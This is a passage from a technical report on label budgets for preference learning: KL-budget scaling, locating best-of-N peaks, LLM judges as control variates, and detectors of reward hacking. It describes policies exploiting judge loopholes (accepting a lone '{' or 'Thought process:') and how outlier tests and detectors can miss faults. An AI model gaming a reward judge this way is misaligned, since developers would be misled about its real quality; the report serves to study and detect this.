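| Labels n | Overlap p | Largest useful KL budget | Equivalent N | Bound on gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
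| 10,000 | 1 | 9.9 | 54,000 | 4.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 14.5 | 5.4 million | 5.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 3.0 | 56 | 2.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.90 |

Collecting 100 times as many labels raises the bound by only 21% at p = 1 and by 58% at p = 0.001. Doubling the bound at p = 1, from 4.45 to 8.90, would take about 80 quadrillion labels. With noise-free labels and p = 1, the all-pairs design achieves a gain of about 2.6 with 10,000 labels and 3.3 with a million (own calculations).

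The value of p matters a great deal, but a developer cannot measure it directly. For the law to make sense, each "response" must stand for a group of similar texts, because a language model almost never repeats a labelled response word for word. If p referred to exact responses, it would be close to zero and the bound would allow almost no gain. Real reward models do better because they generalise from labelled responses to similar ones. Nobody knows how many such groups there are, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one.

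### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 gold-model labels. They recorded the highest gold-score gain at each of ten values of n, for both best-of-N and the exponentially weighted policy π_β. They fitted a straight line to this gain as a function of √log n, log n, √n or n. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each line explains, for four of the ten combinations they tested.

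| Proxy, labels and method | √log n | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noise-free, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noise-free, π_β | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to n or √n, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log n and log n. With noisy labels, log n fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, and statistical tests could not distinguish between the two forms for that proxy even without noise. The tests favoured √log n only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The two forms are hard to tell apart because √log n is almost a straight line in log n over this range, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. The choice has a limited effect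 on predictions. If growth follows √log n, going from 300,000 to 30 million labels would add 59% of the rise already seen, compared with 74% if it follows log n (own calculations).

The fits support the shape of the law but not its exact values, because the slope and intercept of each line were free parameters. They describe the height of the peak, not its position, so they don't directly test the rule that the KL budget should grow like log n. Each peak was the best result according to the gold model, which a developer doesn't have. The experiment increased n by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so it can't show whether more labels on the same prompts would help as much. The reported fits showed no sign of the 2,000-label threshold, perhaps because these proxies started from newer and larger pretrained models than most of those Gao and colleagues used.

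The theory assumes normally distributed rewards. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed towards low scores, but the law still fitted. The labels came from a model, not from people. The experiment also involved no policy training, since both methods only selected or reweighted responses generated by the base policy. Reinforcement learning tends to need much more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a budget that suits best-of-N may be too small for a trained policy.

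### Whether a particular reward model has a peak

Reward models trained on the same number of labels can behave quite differently. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a gold model, with four random seeds for each setting. The rise and fall in gold score was more apparent with fewer labels and more pronounced when they reversed 25% of the labels. But with some proxies the gold score fell from the start, and with others it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large N. A rule based only on the number of labels can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to measure the curve for the reward model in use.

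For best-of-N, the curve depends only on how good the responses are at each proxy rank. Let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at that rank. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that V can turn down only if Q does. As N grows, the weight N × u^(N−1) moves towards the top ranks. At N = 64, half of it is on roughly the top 1% of responses. If Q is wrong only in the top share δ of ranks, V(N) changes by at most about Nδ times the range of the true reward. A fault in the top 0.01% can therefore have almost no effect on V at N = 100 but determine it at N = 100,000.

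A finite pool of responses therefore cannot rule out a later decline in the true reward. In one simulation, the proxy's errors had a slightly heavy tail, which in theory must eventually bring the true reward back to the base policy's average. But the true reward was still rising at N = 512, the largest value tested.

Declines at small N seem uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by proxy reward were correct less often than the average response, and all six were on the same programming task. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, peaking at N = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, it fell as soon as N exceeded 1. Compared with always using N = 32, choosing a maximum N on half of the data raised accuracy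 on the other half by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, but by less than a point across all 65. These results come from known correct answers, which are much more informative than preference labels.

### Why the peak is hard to locate

Suppose a peak exists and the developer wants to find it with preference labels. Near the peak the slope is zero, so at a distance h from it, measured in s, the true reward is about

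R(peak) − c × h²,

where c describes how sharply the curve bends. For the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, this is exact and c equals b. To tell that a setting is worse than the peak, the developer has to detect a difference of c × h². The number of labels in a win-rate test grows as one over the square of the difference, so it is proportional to 1/(c² × h⁴). Halving h multiplies it by 2⁴, or 16.

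The next table applies this to the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, which peaks at N = 147 with a gain of 1. All the figures were calculated for this report using the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detection, assuming that the true reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a small reward difference of x changes the win rate by about x/4.

| Setting compared with the peak | Distance h | True reward lost | Labels to detect the loss |
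|---|---|---|---|
| N = 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 500 |
| N = 25 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 8,000 |
| N = 57 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 128,000 |

Using earlier answers to choose each comparison doesn't remove the problem. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) shows that the reward lost by the setting such a search chooses can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n when comparisons become less reliable as the two options get closer in reward, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward lost is c × h², then h can't shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which again means that halving h takes 16 times as many labels. If labels stayed equally reliable however close the options were, the error could shrink far faster.

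How many more labels it takes to halve the error in locating the peak depends on what the developer can assume about the curve. *Optimal two-stage procedures for estimating location and size of the maximum* (Belitser, Ghosal and van Zanten, 2012) gives the best possible rates for noisy numerical measurements of a smooth curve. If the developer can choose settings as results arrive, halving the error takes 16 times as many measurements when the curve has two well-behaved derivatives and eight times as many when it has three. If the developer must fix the settings in advance, the factors are 32 and about 11. A developer who trusted the best-of-N formula completely would need only four times as many, because they could find the peak by comparing settings far away on either side of it (own calculations). But if the real curve is lopsided, that method puts the peak in the wrong place.

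Sharing samples between settings cuts the number of labels needed to about a quarter (own calculation). If the developer draws 2N responses per prompt and compares the best of the first N with the best of all 2N, the two are the same response half the time, and those prompts need no label. On the remaining prompts, the average difference is twice as large as with separate samples, so fewer labels are enough to detect it. The factor of 16 still applies to each further halving of h.

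True reward changes little near its peak, which makes the peak hard to locate but also less important to find exactly. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with a simple formula for the true reward under best-of-N, which peaks at 0.68 for N = 12 and N = 13 but is still about 0.60 at N = 6 and N = 25 (own calculations). Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many labels, so it makes more sense to set a tolerable loss than to aim for a precise N. When several settings seem equally good, the smallest N is the safest choice. In the example with a peak at N = 147, N = 57 and N = 428 lose the same amount of true reward, but the larger value needs over seven times as many responses and depends on higher proxy ranks, where labels are scarcest.

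## Using automatic judges and detectors to save human labels

A win-rate test needs hundreds of labels per checkpoint, and locating the best strength of optimisation can take thousands. An automatic judge, such as a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, can compare far more pairs at little cost. Its judgements can reduce the number of human labels needed but can't simply replace them, because optimisation may exploit the judge's errors.

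### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Suppose people label n random pairs, each with one response from the newer policy and one from an earlier checkpoint. Let H be 1 if the person prefers the newer response and 0 otherwise. The judge gives a score J to each of these pairs and to m further pairs that nobody labels. The corrected estimate of the win rate is

H̄ₙ − w × (J̄ₙ − J̄ₘ),

where the bars are averages over the n labelled or m unlabelled pairs and w is a weight. If the judge scores the labelled pairs higher than the others, the newer policy was probably lucky in the labelled sample, so the formula lowers its win rate. The bracket is zero on average, so for any fixed w the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Statisticians call J a control variate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine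 a few labels with many machine predictions, is the same method when the target is an average.

The variance of the estimate is

[Var(H) − 2w × Cov(H, J) + w² × Var(J)] / n + w² × Var(J) / m.

With unlimited judge scores the last term vanishes. The best weight is then w = Cov(H, J)/Var(J), which gives a variance of

(1 − ρ²) × Var(H) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(H)/n, so the judge saves a share ρ² of the labels, as *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) also finds. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the number needed to 36%, so detecting a 5-point fall in the recorded win rate takes about 280 labels instead of 780. With only ten times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, the figure is 42% (own calculations).

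The weight usually has to be estimated from the same labels. *PPI++* (2023) shows that the estimate is still at least as precise as human labels alone when n is large. For small n and normally distributed data, the judge helps only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.19 for 30 labels and 0.06 for 280 (own calculations). *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that reusing the labels always makes the estimate look more precise than human labels alone, even if the judge's scores are random. The effect is tiny for one judge and a few hundred labels. But if a developer tries 20 useless judges on 30 labels and keeps the best, it will typically appear to save about 15% of the labels (own calculation).

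Most such methods also assume that earlier labels do not affect which pairs are chosen. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings based on pairs chosen in light of earlier labels.

### Human disagreement limits the saving

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for preference labels. If a share p of people would prefer the newer response in a pair, the best possible judge outputs p, but it can't predict whether the labeller will be one of them. Two people agree on a random pair with probability A, which is the average of p² + (1 − p)² over all pairs. When the win rate is close to one half, no judge can save more than a share 2A − 1 of the labels. The table applies this limit to agreement rates from the earlier section on testing. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

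| Agreement between two people | Highest possible correlation | Fewest labels for a 5-point recorded fall |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (HH-RLHF) | 0.51 | 580 |
| 71.4% (experts on research reports) | 0.65 | 450 |
| 80% (*TaP*) | 0.77 | 310 |

Reaching a correlation of 0.8 would require people to agree with each other at least 82% of the time.

Real judges do worse than this limit. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's choices agreed with human preferences 68.34% of the time. If both choose each side about half the time, the correlation is 0.37 and the judge saves 13% of human labels (own calculation). However, the data came from 5,360 comparisons involving GPT-4-1106-Preview, which won about 76% of them. Leaving ties aside, a judge that always picked that model would agree with people 76% of the time but save no labels, because its choices would have no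 correlation with theirs. GPT-5.2 would save 18% if it picked the model 50% of the time, but only 2% if it picked it 76% of the time (own calculations). Developers should therefore measure the correlation, not the agreement rate. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* suggests raising the correlation by fine-tuning the judge on existing human labels.

### Why the labels must come from the optimised policy

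The correction works only if the labelled pairs are a random sample of the comparisons whose win rate the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the judge and people both put the win rate at 50% on the base policy's responses, but after optimisation the judge puts it at 60% and people would put it at 45%. The old labels show no judge error, so reusing them leaves the estimate at 60%. New labels on the optimised policy's responses would bring it to 45% on average.

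The correlation can also change, just as the proxy's accuracy collapses under strong optimisation in Gans's example. A developer who expects a correlation of 0.8 might collect 280 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall. If the correlation on the optimised policy's output is only 0.3, that chance is 42% (own calculation). A pilot sample from the optimised policy can reveal the lower correlation in time to collect more labels.

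A consistently wrong judge would still be useful if the weight w could be negative, but PPI++ keeps w between 0 and 1, so it would give such a judge zero weight. Whether or not w can be negative, the new human labels correct the judge's bias, so nobody has to validate the judge separately.

### Cheap labels for training a policy

Cheap labels can also reduce the number of expert labels needed for training, but only under much stricter conditions. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) considers a large set of labels from a cheap source and a small set from experts. A policy trained on the cheap labels alone learns only what the cheap source prefers, however many labels there are. The cheap labels help if the policy can learn most of what it needs from them and then needs the expert labels only for a small adjustment.

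The cheap source can give wrong answers, but it must distinguish every pair of prompts that the experts would treat differently. When it treats two prompts similarly, the experts must not treat them very differently. Every pattern of responses the experts want must also be one that the cheap source gives to some prompt, and a few numbers, D in total, must be enough to describe all these patterns. The policy can then learn from cheap labels how to turn a prompt into D numbers and how to turn D numbers into a response. Experts only have to teach it an adapter, a function that maps one set of D numbers to another.

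Zhu and colleagues give the example of student doctors, who recognise which patients are alike and know the range of possible advice but often match the wrong advice to a patient. Crowd workers without medical training would not meet the conditions, because they may not notice which details of a question matter. But the student doctors might not always meet them either. An experienced doctor orders a blood test for a headache that comes on after lying down, while the student blames stress. If the student gave the same advice for every headache, the labels would not separate this dangerous kind from the others, and no adapter could recover the difference. In a clearer case from a conference poster by Zhu and colleagues, the cheap source meets the conditions because it ranks three responses correctly, though with much less confidence, since it divides their log-probabilities by 5.

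The number of expert labels in their guarantee grows exponentially with D. Without cheap labels, it grows exponentially with the dimension of a general text embedding, which is much larger. Both numbers are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove how many labels the cheap source saves. They are also far too high for planning. With ε = 0.05 and the other constants set to 1, the guarantee requires about 6 million expert labels for D = 1 and 47 billion for D = 2 (own calculations). The guarantee also assumes that the shared parts have already been learned perfectly from the cheap labels. Checking the conditions takes expert labels too, since cheap labels alone can't show which distinctions they miss.

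Starting from a hand-written reward function is another way to save human labels, and it has better experimental evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, in simulated tasks, correcting such a function took fewer preference labels than learning a reward from scratch. Some of the alternatives became unstable or got worse with more labels.

### Disagreement between reward models

Some signals need no new labels. An early one is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Coste and colleagues tried two methods, taking the lowest score in the ensemble and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Both prevented over-optimisation under best-of-N, but with reinforcement learning they also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably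 reduced the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles work better when their members also differ in pretraining. Even then, some over-optimisation remained because all the members made similar errors.

Suppose each reward model's score is the true reward plus a shared error and an individual error. The shared error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so comparing their scores can't reveal it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point for ensembles in general. If half the error variance is shared, averaging five models removes 40% of the total error variance, and adding more models can't remove more than 50% (own calculations). In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators first improved at school mathematics and then got worse,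 while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

### An outlier test inside a reward model

Another label-free method looks for responses unlike those of the base policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds this method on InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. Training on preference labels encourages the vector to keep information that predicts the labels and discard the rest. The test has four steps.

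1. Run responses from the base policy and the optimised policy through InfoRM and record their vectors.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the base policy's vectors. For each optimised response with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures distance from the mean relative to how much the base policy's responses normally vary in that direction.
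3. Convert d² into a p-value. If the base policy's vectors are normally distributed in k dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, for example, a response has a p-value below 0.01 if d² exceeds 9.2 (own calculation).
4. Report the share of optimised responses with p-values below 0.01. An unchanged policy should score about 1%.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. When they trained policies against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers. Simpler distance measures separated these responses from the rest much less well. The test failed on the vectors inside an ordinary reward model, where many outliers were not hacked responses. A developer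 therefore has to train InfoRM, but can do so on existing labels and use it to monitor a policy trained against another reward model.

GPT-4 looked for known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so the results don't show that the test finds unfamiliar faults. The test measures how unusual a response is, so it could also flag an unusually good one. It can also miss a fault that InfoRM's vector doesn't record. Suppose the vector contained only the confidence feature from Gans's example. The bad response C would then be 1.25 standard deviations from the base policy's mean, so a policy that always returned C would have no outliers. With a feature that marks C, the distance would be 7 standard deviations (own calculations).

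The 1% false-alarm rate is also approximate, because the researchers removed extreme base-policy responses to make the remaining vectors closer to normally distributed. Running the test on a fresh sample from the base policy would measure the actual rate without human labels.

### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

The outlier test works only once a policy has started to change. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted before training which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first. The judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Some of them accepted worthless responses, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues calculated

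exposure = responses per training step × share that show the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

Exposure is the number of times per step that training would initially reward the pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 20% of the time has an exposure of 2.0, while one that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7 (own calculations).

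They measured acceptance by submitting each pattern to the judge on 471 problems, and frequency by sampling 4,000 responses from the starting policy for each level of difficulty. Neither step needed human labels, because a lone "{" is never a correct answer. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 main runs against seven judges. The policy exploited an error in 12 runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only six of those 12 runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often was the first in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in these runs.

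In six further runs, they added only two patterns to the starting policy, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. They also repeated four earlier runs with one pattern blocked, and the prediction from exposure was correct in three of them.

The researchers had to make the patterns more common by adding them to the policy's training examples. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy showed any of them, an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. Without the additions, no pattern took over within 300 steps. Under the formula for π_β, a fault can become common however rarely the base policy produces it, but real training can only reward responses that it samples. A fault may therefore be absent from a short run but appear in a longer one.

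Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where few other responses earned a reward. Exposure predicts which error is exploited first, but not which ones follow. In several runs, another pattern with a higher acceptance rate later took over. The method also covers only errors the developer already knows to look for. For open-ended responses, people would have to label examples to show that the judge was wrong.

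### Language models as detectors

A language model can also read responses and flag apparent reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows and tested six models on 5,021 open-ended examples. The table shows four of the models. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random hacked example higher than a random clean one. The last column is our own calculation for a setting where one response in 100 is hacked, assuming that half of the benchmark's examples are hacked.

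| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% | 2% |

Even when most of its alarms are false, a detector can save many labels by narrowing down what people need to check. In the earlier example with q = 0.01 and g = 0.1, a perfect detector reduced the number of labels from 6,700 to 67. A detector as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would reduce it to about 230, if people can recognise the false alarms (own calculation).

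Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of data. The four strongest detectors tested on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two datasets where models used tools over many steps, and the share of hacked examples they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in many other ways, so tool use may not be the cause. Removing the model's written reasoning from the examples made one detector better and another worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a benchmark score will carry over to a new policy.

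### What it costs to validate a detector

Before relying on a detector when it flags nothing, a developer needs to know how often it misses real cases. As when checking one fixed comparison rule, if the detector catches all of 59 randomly chosen real cases, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. If one response in 100 is a real case, the developer needs to label about 5,900 responses on average to find 59, and about 7,200 to have a 95% chance of finding that many. If the detector misses one case, the number needed rises from 59 to 93. A detector that misses 1% of real cases would still miss at least one of 59 cases 45% of the time (own calculations).

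Labelling only the responses that the detector passed saves almost no labels. At a 5% miss rate, one response in 2,000 is a missed case, and ruling out a rate that high also takes about 6,000 labels. These counts assume that people always recognise a real case. If each judgement is right 73% of the time, only about 3% of the responses that one person calls hacked are actually hacked, so each suspected case needs several opinions (own calculations).

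*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tests automatic detectors in games and simulated control tasks. The detectors caught 81.7% of hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These figures come from the 2,156 episodes that experts labelled, because labelling the other 13,091 would have cost too much. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a language model developer can't observe.

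For a single checkpoint, a win-rate test uses 780 labels, far fewer than the 5,900 used to validate a detector, although the test may miss a rare fault. The detector becomes worthwhile if the developer can reuse it on many checkpoints without validating it again.

Finding cases takes fewer labels when they are common. If 69% of an optimised policy's responses are bad, as in the earlier example with βm = 10, about 86 labels yield 59 cases (own calculation). But those cases may all be of one kind, so they provide little evidence of how often the detector misses other kinds. If the developer then penalises flagged responses during training, the policy may shift towards cases that the detector misses, so the next validation needs new cases from the retrained policy.

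## Checking the assumptions behind the numbers

The classical bounds on learning a comparison rule need little more than independent labels, but they guarantee only that the rule will agree with future labels. Guaranteeing that it will order responses by true reward requires further assumptions about how labels arise. A false assumption can slow learning, so that the developer needs more labels, or leave an error that more labels won't reduce. The table covers six assumptions. Regret bounds also need the coverage and tail conditions discussed earlier.

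| Assumption | Results that rely on it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model class contains the true reward | Regret bounds for χPO, pessimism and similar methods | Error stops shrinking at the level of the best available model |
| One score per response explains all preferences | Every Bradley–Terry bound | Lasting error, and covering one good policy is no longer enough |
| Annotators want the same things | Every Bradley–Terry bound, and any reading of a win rate as average benefit | More labels can make a wrong answer more certain |
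| Annotators see everything that matters | Every claim about true reward, including win-rate tests | Lasting error |
| Annotators have no biases in common | Every claim about true reward, including win-rate tests | Lasting error |
| Labels are independent | Every label count | Slower learning, and a lasting error if the group of annotators is fixed |

### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

Training a reward model produces scores even when no scores in the model class match people's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues proved which scores it produces. For one pair of responses, let ω be the share of labels that prefer y to y′, and let p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) be the share that the reward model predicts. The average log-loss on this pair is

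−ω log p − (1 − ω) log(1 − p) = H(ω) + KL(ω ‖ p).

Because H(ω) does not depend on the scores, training with unlimited labels minimises the average of KL(ω ‖ p), weighting each pair by how often people compare it. Here KL(ω ‖ p) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities ω and p. The result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences by this measure.

How often people compare each pair of responses can determine which response scores highest. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives every response the same score. If they compare A with B ten times as often as each other pair, the scores are about 0.17 for A, 0 for C and −0.17 for B. Strong optimisation then always returns A, even though 60% of people prefer C to A. If they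 compare B with C most often, B scores highest instead (own calculations).

In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could match them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 131,072 labels, the scores learned from either set were close to that model. But the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.066 with the altered preferences and 0.028 with the original ones. This gap was no smaller than it had been with 128 labels.

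A developer can find such a misfit by collecting several labels on each pair and comparing the observed rate with the predicted one. Detecting a typical misfit of 6.6 points takes about 41,000 labels with two labels per pair, but only about 4,500 with ten per pair (own calculations). Repeat labels are therefore more useful here than in a win-rate test, where it is better to label new pairs.

The way the dataset was built is a warning sign that is easier to check. When someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, an example from Pukdee and colleagues, the pair lacks the independence that would guarantee a Bradley–Terry fit. This doesn't prove a misfit, because dependent pairs can still have Bradley–Terry preferences. Independence is also hard to test on text. If a misfit remains, a richer model class may reduce it. Labelling more of the pairs that the optimised policy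 will have to choose between at least moves the remaining error to where it does less harm.

### How much a small misfit matters

No model of human choice is exactly right, so label counts would be of little use if a tiny error in that model could make the learned reward badly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether this can happen when rewards are learned from demonstrations of a task rather than from comparisons.

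Their first theorem shows that, for any dataset of continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every situation, yet causes a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible value. But the construction is contrived, because it changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset.

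Their second theorem bounds the average squared error in the reward parameters by (2/c) × KL(human ‖ model), where c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let L(θ) be the average log-likelihood of the human's choices under the assumed model, θ* the true parameters and θ̃ the parameters that maximise L. If L curves by at least c in every direction, then

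L(θ*) ≤ L(θ̃) − (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

No model can achieve a higher average log-likelihood than the human's actual choice probabilities. Their average log-likelihood exceeds L(θ*) by KL(human ‖ model), so L(θ̃) can exceed L(θ*) by at most that amount.

This version of the argument also applies to preference labels. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but click at random 5% of the time, a true score difference of 1 is estimated as 0.94, and a difference of 6 as only 3.6 (own calculations). The larger difference shrinks more because the likelihood is almost flat for very unequal pairs and c is tiny there. The order is right in both cases.

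Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic theorem. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated chance or overvalued immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated players who had false beliefs about the engine and players who were still learning. In every simulation, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to their behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sudden failures.

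That is good evidence against the contrived worst case, but each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad. The experiments also measured error in that parameter, not the regret of a policy that exploits a reward model's mistakes.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

In the example with A, B and C, people's majority preferences form a cycle, so no score can put all three pairs in the majority's order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that only cycles rule out such a score, and that any cycle contains a cycle of three responses. A developer therefore only needs to look for cycles of three. Even so, testing three 60–40 majorities takes about 590 labels in total for an 80% chance of detecting each one, and all three would be detected only about half the time (own calculations).

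Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If three people rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Preferences without cycles may still not fit a Bradley–Terry model, because scores can put the responses in the right order and still predict the wrong probabilities.

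When no response beats all the others, a natural goal is the minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the symmetrical cycle, this policy returns each response a third of the time. But aiming for a minimax winner requires labels with broader coverage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, pessimistic methods can match any policy whose responses the labels cover well. Huang and colleagues proved in their χPO paper that this is impossible for general preferences. They constructed two cases in which some minimax winner makes every response less than three times as likely as the base policy does. Yet with any number of labels, every method has an average gap of at least 1/8 in one of the cases. On their scale, this means the best rival wins at least 53% of comparisons with the learned policy on average (own calculation).

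A simpler example, constructed for this report, shows why. The base policy returns *a* and *b* equally often and never returns *c*, and people are evenly split between *a* and *b*. In the first case, *a* beats *c* two-thirds of the time, and *c* always beats *b*. The second case is the same with *a* and *b* swapped. The minimax winner is *a* in the first case and *b* in the second, and the labels cover both responses. But labels comparing *a* with *b* look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot identify the safe response. Without knowing which case holds, even the best mixture of all three responses loses to some rival at least 58% of the time in at least one of the cases. Three labels comparing *b* with *c* would identify the right case with at least 96% probability.

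This problem could not arise if each response had a single score, because two equally good responses would do equally well against *c*. For general preferences, the labels also have to cover the policies that might compete with a good one. Huang and colleagues give a version of χPO that repeatedly trains the policy against itself. It needs labels that cover more than a single good policy, but not every policy.

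### Annotators who want different things

Suppose six annotators in ten gain 1 from response A compared with B, and the other four lose 3. The average effect of A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If each annotator always picks the response that is better for them, 60% of labels favour A. The majority favours A with a probability of 75% for 11 labels, 98% for 101 labels and almost 100% for 1,001. More labels therefore make the developer more confident in the response that is worse on average. (All figures for this example are own calculations.)

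The learned score difference approaches log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of A. If the base policy returns each response half the time, optimising at β = 10 raises A's share to 98%. The proxy reward rises, but the average effect, measured against always returning B, falls from −0.30 to −0.59. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even with unlimited labels and no annotator mistakes.

Calling A worse assumes that the true reward is the average and that gains and losses can be compared between people. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would call A better, and by that standard the labels are right. But if the average is the goal, no method can recover it from these labels, because different averages can produce the same labels. If the four annotators lost only 1 each, the average effect would be +0.2, but the distribution of every label would be unchanged.

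Noise can help in this case. If the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own rewards, only 46% of labels favour A, because people with stronger preferences make fewer mistakes. But if everyone's choices responded about 1.6 times as strongly to rewards, most labels would favour A again.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training with unlimited labels on uniformly chosen pairs ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance of being preferred to another response. It also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited labels. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can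 differ when a response matters a great deal to a minority. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students.

Borda count also depends on which alternatives appear in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three responses and two equally common types of user. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO prefers, even with unlimited labels. The paper also estimates rewards for three political groups from 5,101 people's survey answers about buying an electric vehicle. Borda count's top answer was only the second or third choice of each group, and a moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed which answer ranked first.

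Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average benefit these effects can cost. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers one response to another with probability σ(τ × the difference in utility). If each user gives only one comparison, then for any method there is a population in which the best achievable average utility is at least

(τ/2) × (1 + e^(−τ)) / (1 − e^(−τ))

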